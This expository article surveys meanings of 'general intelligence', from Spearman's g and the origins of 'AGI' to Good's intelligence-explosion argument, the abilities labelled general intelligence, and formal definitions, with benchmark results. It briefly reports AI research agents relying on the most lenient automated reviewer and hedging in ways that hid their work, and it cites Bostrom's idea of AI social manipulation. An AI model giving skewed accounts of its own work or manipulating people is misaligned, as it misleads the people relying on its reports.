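# The meanings of "general intelligence", and whether intelligence is like processor speed

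## Where the term comes from and the words the argument needs

General intelligence is ability across many kinds of problem rather than just one. Psychologists usually use the term for the pattern that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use it for something that a machine might have but a chess program lacks. They disagree about what that is, and the candidates include human-like reasoning, skill at designing AI and skill with language.

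The disagreement matters most in arguments about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. People who make these arguments often treat intelligence as a quantity, like processor speed, so that a system with more of it does better at everything. Critics doubt that such a quantity exists.

### Spearman's pattern in test scores

The psychological sense is the older one. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman set out to repair what he saw as a failure of experimental psychology, then a young science. Researchers could time a button press very exactly in the laboratory, but nobody had shown that such measurements had much to do with thinking outside it. Spearman looked for the link with correlations, which are numbers between −1 and 1. Two rankings that match exactly have a correlation of 1, and two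 unrelated rankings have a correlation of about 0.

He tested schoolchildren on how finely they could detect differences in pitch, light and weight, and compared the results with how the same children did in class. His cleanest data came from a preparatory school for boys, where he worked with thirty-three pupils, twenty-two of whom took music lessons. He had their examination rankings in four subjects, a ranking for musical talent, and their scores at telling tones apart. He observed these correlations:

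| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Telling tones apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Telling tones apart | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All the correlations are positive, even between skills that look unrelated. Musical talent correlated more strongly with mathematics (0.51) than with telling tones apart (0.40). Spearman explained this by proposing that all these activities draw, to differing degrees, on one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which he provisionally named General Intelligence. He estimated its correlation at 0.99 with classics, 0.86 with mathematics, 0.70 with music and 0.44 with telling weights apart.

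Correcting for measurement error raised those estimates considerably. Inaccurate tests make two abilities look less related than they are, so Spearman divided the average correlation between two groups of tests by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group. In a village school this raised the correlation from an observed 0.38 to 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or roughly 1. He concluded that whatever the measures of intelligence have in common is the same thing that the tests of the senses have in common. His sample of two dozen children was small for such a broad conclusion.

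Psychologists now call the factor g. In its modest sense, g is only a statistic that summarizes the positive correlations among people's scores on different tests. David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) distinguishes this statistic from the stronger claim that a single mental capacity causes the correlations. Spearman believed the stronger claim and thought g tapped into "mental energy", according to Science News' *Essence of g*. Psychologists still dispute whether a single capacity causes the correlations.

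Krakauer also makes a point that readers who know the phrase from AI can easily miss, which is that in psychology it describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. If everyone in a town can cook, navigate and keep accounts, but the best cooks are no likelier than anyone else to be good navigators or accountants, then everyone is versatile but there is no general intelligence in Spearman's sense. By contrast, there is some evidence of a g factor in mice.

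### Narrow machines and the name "AGI"

Computer scientists took up the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, because they wanted a word for versatility. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it was a narrow system, meaning one that performs well in a single domain and cannot carry the skill elsewhere. It could not even play draughts. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that some researchers thought their colleagues had lost sight of the field's original aim, a broadly capable, humanlike machine, and used the new term to return to it. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, regards the term as a pejorative. She thinks it split the field into people with serious aims and people playing games, though some of the work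 on games later helped the whole field.

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which warned of a new arms race. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can replace people in almost any phase of industrial or military operations, such as running a mine or factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. These systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

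The term did not spread from there. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel takes credit for spreading it, though not for coining it. In about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested Artificial General Intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing, but Goertzel disliked the implication that everyone else's systems were weak. "Strong AI" also had a separate meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

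In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues date his suggestion to 2001 and add that he did not know of Gubrud's paper. They also quote the definition in Goertzel and Pennachin's book, which differs from Gubrud's, so the term had two definitions before many people used it. The book defines AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that they did not know about when they were created. This definition does not compare machines with people, so a machine could satisfy it and still be worse than most adults at most things, whereas Gubrud's definition requires a machine to match a human brain.

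Goertzel liked the name "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) partly because it recalled the g factor, though he was interested in breadth rather than correlations. He grants that no real system will ever be totally general, and that some are just more general than others. Krakauer finds that AI researchers have continued to debate "general intelligence" largely without reference to psychologists' work on it. In 2023, Microsoft researchers announced that the language model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides in the resulting dispute largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted as general intelligence.

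### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

How people use the phrase would be a small matter but for an argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in three steps:

1. Suppose that someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defines as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
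2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

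Good left the repetition in his third step implicit. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) states it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, where the machine builds a smarter version of itself, that version builds a smarter one again, and so on until the result vastly exceeds any human. The argument then depends heavily on what "smarter" means. Good defines his machine by all intellectual activities, but his second step uses only one of them, the design of machines. Critics dispute whether gains in that one bring gains in the rest.

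The argument also seems to need intelligence to come in amounts. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, states the key assumption as a proportion, in which raising a system's intelligence by some amount raises the intelligence of the systems it can design by the same amount. Yudkowsky illustrates the question with a nuclear reactor, where neutrons cause fissions that release more neutrons. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first human-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was only 1.0006, and the neutron level still doubled every two minutes. The corresponding figure for AI would be the improvement a system can make to its successors for each unit of improvement in itself, and calculating it would require a unit of intelligence.

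### Clock speed, architecture, emulation and overhead

A processor is the part of a computer that carries out instructions. It works in regular ticks, called cycles, and its clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second. An ordinary laptop might run at three gigahertz, which is three billion cycles per second. Raising the clock speed makes the processor finish sooner without changing what it does, just as a recorded lecture played at double speed takes half the time but has the same words in the same order, including the same mistakes.

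It is not obvious whether this kind of speed is part of intelligence. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties and leave out response speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They would still measure it, because a system that takes six hours to do a one-minute job is not very useful.

Architecture is how a computer or a mind is organised, as opposed to how fast it runs. Suppose one supermarket has a single cashier who needs one minute per customer, and another has eight cashiers who each need four minutes per customer. A lone customer gets out sooner from the first shop. But if forty customers arrive at once, the first shop needs forty minutes to serve them all, and the second needs twenty. Good was already aware of the distinction between speed and architecture in 1965. He expected computers to gain a speed advantage over the brain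 of "say a million", measured in pulses, but he still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many things at the same time.

Emulation is running another system's procedure step by step to get the same outputs. For example, a program that runs old console games on a laptop reads each instruction meant for the console's chip and carries out laptop instructions with the same effect. The game then behaves as it did on the console, bugs included. Writing a new game that looks and plays like the old one would be imitation, and the new game might behave differently in any situation the programmer hadn't thought to check.

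Emulation costs extra steps. The overhead is the factor by which a task takes more steps under emulation than on the original system. A cook who follows a recipe in a foreign language and looks up every word makes the same dish with more effort, and if each step of the recipe turns into ten, the overhead is 10. Speed can make up for this. Suppose that a task takes N steps on the original machine, which performs v steps per second, and that the emulating machine performs w steps per second with an overhead of c. The original finishes in N/v seconds and the emulator in cN/w, so the emulator is quicker whenever w/v is greater than c. A laptop that performs a thousand times as many steps per second as an old console, at an overhead of 50, could run the game at twenty times its proper speed. (It also needs enough memory to hold everything that the console held.)

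One reply to critics of the processor comparison depends on these terms. If a smarter system could emulate a less intelligent mind quickly enough, it could match that mind at every task, however different their architectures.

Some current work treats AI progress as movement along a single scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, formalises it as a rise in a system's expected performance across a very broad set of tasks, though a higher average does not guarantee a better result on each task. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems require different abilities, some of which are in tension with each other.

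These widely differing positions involve two disputes. The first is whether "general intelligence" has one meaning or several that people confuse. The second is whether intelligence is a single quantity like clock speed, so that a system with more of it does every task faster.

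## Five abilities that are each called general intelligence

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, play office politics, tell jokes and grease cars, according to Scientific American. His list mixes verbal, social and mechanical skills, and many people have one of these without the others.

Later writers have mostly stopped counting manual skills, such as using a spanner, as part of general intelligence, because robots still struggled with laundry and doorknobs long after computers had mastered arithmetic. AI researchers now tend to use the term for one of five abilities: reasoning as people do, designing AI systems, modelling other people, using language, or forecasting. Researchers have tests for all five, and AI systems do much better on some than on others.

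### Reasoning as people do

Human-like reasoning is the ability to solve an unfamiliar problem from a few facts or examples, about as well as a person could. Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI relied on this ability, since his machines had to acquire general knowledge and reason with it. On a stricter reading, the machine must also reach its answer by human-like steps. But Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind told Scientific American that her team deliberately graded what systems can do, not how they do it.

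Unfamiliar problems are hard to find for a model that has read much of the internet. The AI researcher François Chollet objects that developers can "buy" a high score on most tests with enough practice material (Fletcher and Khan, 2026, *Pathways to AGI*). His own test, ARC, consists of puzzles meant to be new to the solver. In the original version, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In the latest version, the solver plays small games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions it takes compared with a person.

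Scores on this test depend heavily on the set-up. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes two results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The model scored 13.3% in the official set-up, which deleted its private reasoning after every action and eventually deleted its older moves too. It scored 38.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text, when testers let it keep its reasoning and condensed the old moves instead of deleting them. A person would also do badly at a new game if they forgot their thoughts after every move.

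Even 38.3% is well short of a human player. Models also struggled to get better at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly, according to *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), from the research group Epoch AI. Yet language models now solve important open problems in mathematics, which very few people can do. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores have probably risen. But in mid-2026, language models could do some proofs better than most mathematicians while being worse than an ordinary adult at learning a new game.

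### Designing AI systems

Designing AI means making an AI system more capable or building a more capable successor. The second step of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends only on this ability. A machine could be bad at conversation and still set off the explosion if it was good enough at designing better machines.

But the work includes deciding what to try, inventing a method, writing the code, launching and watching the training run, and judging whether the results mean anything. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, are already good at the parts that have a known method. One such part is post-training, the extra training that turns a raw text-predicting model into a useful assistant. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents post-trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in 104 hours for about $12,000, without a stronger model to learn from. Their version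 scored 67.3 on the tests that guided its development, compared with 66.5 for the vendor's release. On a second set of tests, not used in development, it scored 48.2 and the vendor's release scored 47.9.

*RSI Arena* (2026) found agents further behind. Ten agents each post-trained a model, and the researchers measured how much of the gap to NVIDIA's finished version each one closed. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap across twelve benchmarks, and the weakest closed 32%. Agents that used more computing power did no better. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip that trains AI models), and people rated its model above those of two agents that used about 1,000 GPU-hours each. Ten agents are too few to settle much, but here computing power didn't make up for poor choices about how to use it.

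Inventing a method is harder for agents. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran an AI research contest in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models worked without internet access. The company found large differences between the models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resembled ones in the existing literature.

Research also requires choosing a direction. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, without access to the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the AI model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents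 with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

The agents' engineering was mostly sound. One agent fixed four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing system directory. It also spotted a statistical error in a result that seemed to overturn its main finding. But the agents had poor judgement about what was worth pursuing. They proposed ideas that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after quick tests on small or low-quality datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never changed course after that. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000.

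*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, acknowledges that this method has limits. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a very small sample, and the lead model, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer the strongest.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for the company's own agents. It estimates that from March to October their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of tasks that involved launching them, and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models. So "skill at designing AI" is made up of several skills, and a single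 score for it would depend on how many tasks of each type the tester included.

But AI systems can speed up AI research without doing the whole job. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied progress at Anthropic in November 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi quotes METR's main estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and it thinks AI doing AI research probably explains most of the acceleration. A company can evidently gain a lot from agents that are good at running experiments but bad at thinking them up, as long as its staff supply the ideas.

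### Modelling other people

Modelling people means using what someone says and does to work out what they believe, what they want and what they will probably do next. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation, meaning the ability to model people well enough to persuade and manipulate them, as one of six "superpowers" that an AI system might have.

Psychologists often test theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. For example, Anna puts her chocolate in a drawer and goes out, and Ben moves it to a cupboard while she is away. The psychologists then ask where Anna will look for it. Anyone who says "the cupboard" has confused what they know with what Anna knows. James Strachan and colleagues gave this kind of test to language models and 1,907 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). OpenAI's GPT-4 did at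 least as well as the people on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, where somebody says something hurtful without realising it. The researchers attributed this to caution, because GPT-4 would not say whether the speaker had known the fact that made the remark hurtful, but answered well when they asked which was more likely.

Other researchers have tested whether models can predict how real people respond. Luke Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments involving more than 100,000 Americans. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects, and did about as well on unpublished studies, which it could not have read. These were average effects, which are much easier to predict than one person's reaction.

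Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) came closer to what Bostrom has in mind. They had 900 people hold short online debates against either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political leaning, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates where one side did better.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models probably do better on all three tests. But the tests are fairly easy for a machine. A false-belief story contains every relevant fact and ends with a question about somebody's mind. In ordinary work, a model has to notice without being asked that a colleague has misunderstood. The rejected research papers suggest that agents still had trouble with this kind of understanding in 2026. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, found it impossible to tell quickly "what is noise and what is important", and the other, David Africa, thought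 the hedging often hid what the agent had done. The agents wrote fluently, but apparently without a good idea of what a reader needed to know.

The agents also put too much weight on the most lenient of several automated review tools that gave them feedback, and they cited it in their final reports.

### Using language

Using language means understanding and producing ordinary speech or writing on any subject. Alan Turing made it a test of machine intelligence in 1950. He suggested that the question "can machines think?" was too vague to answer, and proposed replacing it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing liked the game because the judge could bring up anything, from poetry to chess. He expected that by about the year 2000, machines would fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes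 of questions.

He was too optimistic about the date. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game with five-minute conversations. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had instructed it to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without those instructions. They picked ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, 23% of the time. The instructions about how to act roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, though the model was equally fluent without them.

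This suggests that the game measures more than language. To win, a machine has to guess what the judge expects of a human and supply it. This requires modelling people, an ability that the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences separates from language. Fletcher and Khan list linguistic, logical-mathematical and interpersonal intelligence among his eight or more categories. The game also sometimes rewards a machine for hiding its ability. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the machine takes about thirty seconds to do an addition and then gets it wrong, as a person might.

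For language alone, exams and reading tests are more direct, and current models do very well on them. But Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine with a good result on such a test may not be able to do what a person with that result could do. An examiner who passes a law student assumes that the student has many abilities the exam doesn't test, such as noticing when a client is upset, and this assumption is usually safe for people.

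### Forecasting

Forecasting is the ability to give accurate probabilities to future events. A good forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and decisive, meaning that they don't just say 50% to everything. Bostrom also relies on this ability in an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning, which is different from skill at manipulating people.

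The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. As of October 2025, the language model GPT-4.5 averaged 0.101 and superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, averaged 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

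That gap has since more or less closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its benchmark. One criticism is that, for some questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current prediction market price, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. An entrant could have done better than most of the field on those questions by copying the price, so matching superforecasters there is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds.

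AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the edition of the Metaculus Cup that ended on September 5, 2026. The Cup is a seasonal tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, and no AI had won it before. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Entrants earned the most points by being closest to the truth for longest. Jeffrey Liang, a man in Texas, built the winning bot by himself in less than 150 hours, for a couple of thousand dollars. The Cup doesn't attract all the best human forecasters, and because it covers only four months, it can't show who is better at forecasting several years ahead.

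Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which was effectively a tie, because two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 93.5% of the time by chance (p = 0.935). The bots had been 11.3 points behind in the third quarter of 2024, 20.03 behind in the second quarter of 2025, and 1.25 behind in spring 2026. Individual professionals still held the top four places on the combined leaderboard. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of ten, finishing 12.08 points behind the professionals.

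Forecasting is also the ability where speed seems to help most. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is by a forecaster who works with a company that builds forecasting bots. He used to think that human judgement would keep people ahead, but now thinks that people often use judgement as a substitute for analysis that would take too long. An AI agent can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. For one question, the company's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. He still sees errors, such as misapplied probability and overconfidence, though human forecasters make these too.

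### Four minds compared

The table compares four minds on the five abilities. The mathematician is invented, though most people who have spent time in a university will have met someone similar.

| | Human-like reasoning | Designing AI | Modelling people | Using language | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Only about chess | None | None | None | Only the course of a game |
| Chimpanzee | Some, mainly about food, tools and rivals | None | Some | A limited number of signs | Very short-range |
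| Gifted mathematician with poor social judgement | Excellent | Probably good, with training | Poor | Good | Good on numbers, poor where people's choices decide the outcome |
| Language model of 2026 | Excellent on some proofs, weak on new games | Good at known recipes, poor at inventing methods | Good on written tests, doubtful in practice | Excellent | About level with professionals |

The chess engine is the simplest case. It looks further ahead than any human player, but it has no model of its opponent. It generally assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so it plays the same way against a grandmaster as against a beginner.

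The chimpanzee is more surprising, because it does better at modelling others than at most of the other abilities. In an experiment by Christopher Krupenye and colleagues (2016), apes watched films in which somebody moved an object while an actor was away. When the actor came back, many apes looked first where the actor wrongly believed the object was. Chimpanzees living with human teachers have learned to use a hundred or more signs, but with little or no grammar.

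Neither the animal nor the engine would count as generally intelligent on any of the usual definitions, so perhaps it isn't surprising that their abilities are lopsided. The mathematician and the language model are harder cases. The mathematician has a lot of general intelligence if it means skill at reasoning or designing AI, but little if it means skill at modelling people. The language model is better than most people at language and forecasting, but worse than experienced researchers at open-ended AI research. Which of the two is more intelligent depends on which ability is meant.

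### The case for a shared core

Many researchers would say that the table overemphasizes surface differences. In their view, all five abilities depend on something more basic, such as the ability to learn or predict, and a system that gets better at that will get better at all five, perhaps at slightly different times.

The strongest evidence for this comes from comparing people with chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains and otherwise fairly similar, yet people are better at all five abilities and at many other things, including navigation, algebra and building bridges. Most of these are too recent for evolution to have prepared our ancestors for each one separately. Yudkowsky, among others, infers that a fairly small set of changes to the brain improved something that all these tasks rely on. The tasks may look unrelated only because we don't see the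 mental work behind them. Captaining a ship and fighting with a spear, for example, both involve planning in stages and correcting one's movements as one goes.

A rival explanation of the same facts is that language came first, or at least contributed most, because it let people pass on what they learned. The cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan writes in Scientific American that high-school students now pass calculus classes, which almost no one could have done a few hundred years ago. He doesn't think the students are necessarily more intelligent than their ancestors, but they have inherited more knowledge. If so, some of the human lead over chimpanzees comes from libraries and schools rather than from each person's general ability. Still, chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn calculus, so the brain must account for a good part of the difference.

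The second piece of evidence is how language models have developed. Developers first train them to predict the next word in a text, which takes many skills. To continue a proof, a model needs some mathematics, and to continue a quarrel in a novel, it needs some idea of what the characters want. Weather models learn from weather data, but the forecasting bots on Metaculus run on the same general language models as everyday chatbots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes a change of mind about whether language models could forecast well. The earlier doubt was that they didn't seem able to produce new insights, and it faded partly because they had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. This inference makes sense only if skill at mathematics is a sign of skill at forecasting, and the tournament results suggest that it was right.

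Prime Intellect's contest also gives some support. The stronger models in it were better at every stage of research, from choosing experiments to carrying them out and interpreting noisy results.

A shared core may not explain all of this, because a few companies spend huge sums on making their models better at everything that customers and researchers care about, and would do so whether or not the abilities had anything in common. A town that becomes rich may get a better hospital and a better orchestra in the same decade, even though surgery and music are different skills. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to see a model improve at something that nobody had trained it for. The forecasting bots come closest to this, although their makers add outside data and other refinements, and learn from the bots' mistakes by re-running them on past questions.

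Even if there is a core, it allows for large gaps. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on six models that attempted real tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, top Epoch's index of scores across many benchmarks. Ordinary work therefore depends partly on something the benchmarks leave out.

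The gap matters most for Good's argument, which depends on the ability where models have been weakest, inventing better ways to build AI. If the five abilities do share a core, general improvements in models should close that gap even without work aimed at it. This will be difficult to check because the leading AI companies are already trying to close it.

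## Formal definitions and thresholds, and why they disagree

If "general intelligence" can mean any of five abilities, one remedy is to define it exactly. Researchers have proposed formulas, a score out of 100 and a series of levels, and companies have put thresholds into charters and contracts. These definitions give different results for the same machines because they measure different things or weight the same things differently.

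### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected more than seventy existing definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is whatever the agent acts on and gets responses from, such as a maze, a market or an opponent at cards. They then turned the idea into a formula:

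Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π)

- π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a program.
- μ is one environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, including many that nobody would care about.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reward stands in for achieving a goal.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simple environments have short programs.
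- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, the sum of its rewards after weighting.

The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn quickly to score well. The formula doesn't refer to people, bodies or language, which Fletcher and Khan see as its main attraction. But it can't be used as a practical test, because there are infinitely many environments and mathematicians have proved that no program can calculate K(μ) in every case.

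A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Suppose that on one machine a maze takes 20 bits to describe and a card game takes 30. Another machine has a built-in instruction for dealing cards, so there the card game takes 20 bits and the maze takes 30. Ann earns 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 at cards, and Bob does the reverse. If these were the only two environments, Ann would score almost nine times as high as Bob on the first machine and about a ninth as high on the second.

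This effect has only a loose limit. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs with the help of a translator, so K(μ) can differ between two machines by at most the length of the translator. That difference is harmless for many purposes, but K(μ) is in the exponent of Legg and Hutter's formula, so a translator of only 100 bits allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

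*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), by Jan Leike and Hutter himself, shows how much the choice of reference machine can matter. For any agent that a computer could run, however stupid, there is a reference machine on which the shortest programs describe worlds that give high rewards for behaving exactly like that agent and no reward ever again after the first deviation. On that machine the stupid agent gets almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". A defender can fairly reply that nobody would choose such a contrived machine, but then the definition depends on somebody's sense of which machines are natural.

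The formula also ignores how long the agent takes to think. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran argues that if intelligence is behaviour well suited to the circumstances, speed is presumably part of it. On that view, a machine that can run anyone's procedure, but much more slowly, could be much less intelligent than the agent it imitates.

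### Chollet's definition: efficiency at learning

Suppose that two people have the same chess rating, and one of them reached it in a year and the other in ten. They are equally good at chess, but most people would guess that the quick learner is more intelligent. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, made this the basis of his definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). For him, a system's intelligence is its efficiency at acquiring new skills over some stated range of tasks. The definition controls for three things:

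- priors, meaning what the system knew before it started, including anything that its designers built in;
- experience, meaning how much practice it had;
- generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the test differs from what the system and its designers had already met.

Leaving out some details, Chollet's measure is the average over tasks of

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

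If two systems reach the same skill on an equally unfamiliar task, but one needed a hundred times as much prior knowledge and practice, that one scores a hundred times lower. Deep Blue would score close to zero, because its programmers had already worked out how to handle the situations it would face. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't correct for prior knowledge or practice, so a machine with the right answers built in scores the same as one that had to discover them, if both collect the same reward.

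Chollet tried to put this into practice with his ARC puzzles, which are meant to require only knowledge that small children have, such as that objects persist and can be counted. But outsiders don't know how much a language model has read or practised, so they can't calculate the fraction's denominator. An ARC score therefore measures skill at fairly unfamiliar tasks, which is only part of what Chollet defined.

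Those scores have changed quickly. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. On the newer test with games, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, and 99.9% with an adapter that let it keep its reasoning between moves. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Ordinary adults have therefore lost most of the advantage they had at new games in mid-2026, at least for games of this type. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

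### A score based on human mental tests

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult at mental tasks. To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The theory puts Spearman's g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

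They divide intelligence into ten domains, each worth 10 points, and adapt human tests to each. A machine that does everything a well-educated adult can do would get 100. They left out physical abilities, such as movement and touch, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors. These are the scores they gave to two OpenAI models:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
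|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The zeros for storing memories mean that neither model could retain on Friday what it was taught on Monday. Users get round this by pasting everything relevant into each conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and think they make a system look more general than it is. Similarly, web search can hide a model's frequent errors in recalling facts.

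The ten domains don't fit the five abilities from the previous section well. Theory of mind is worth 2 points out of 100, a fifth as much as speed, although other domains also cover some social skills, such as reading faces. Forecasting has no domain of its own, and designing AI is missing. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "recursive AI" as a system that can carry out the whole process of AI research without people, and say it might arrive before or after AGI.

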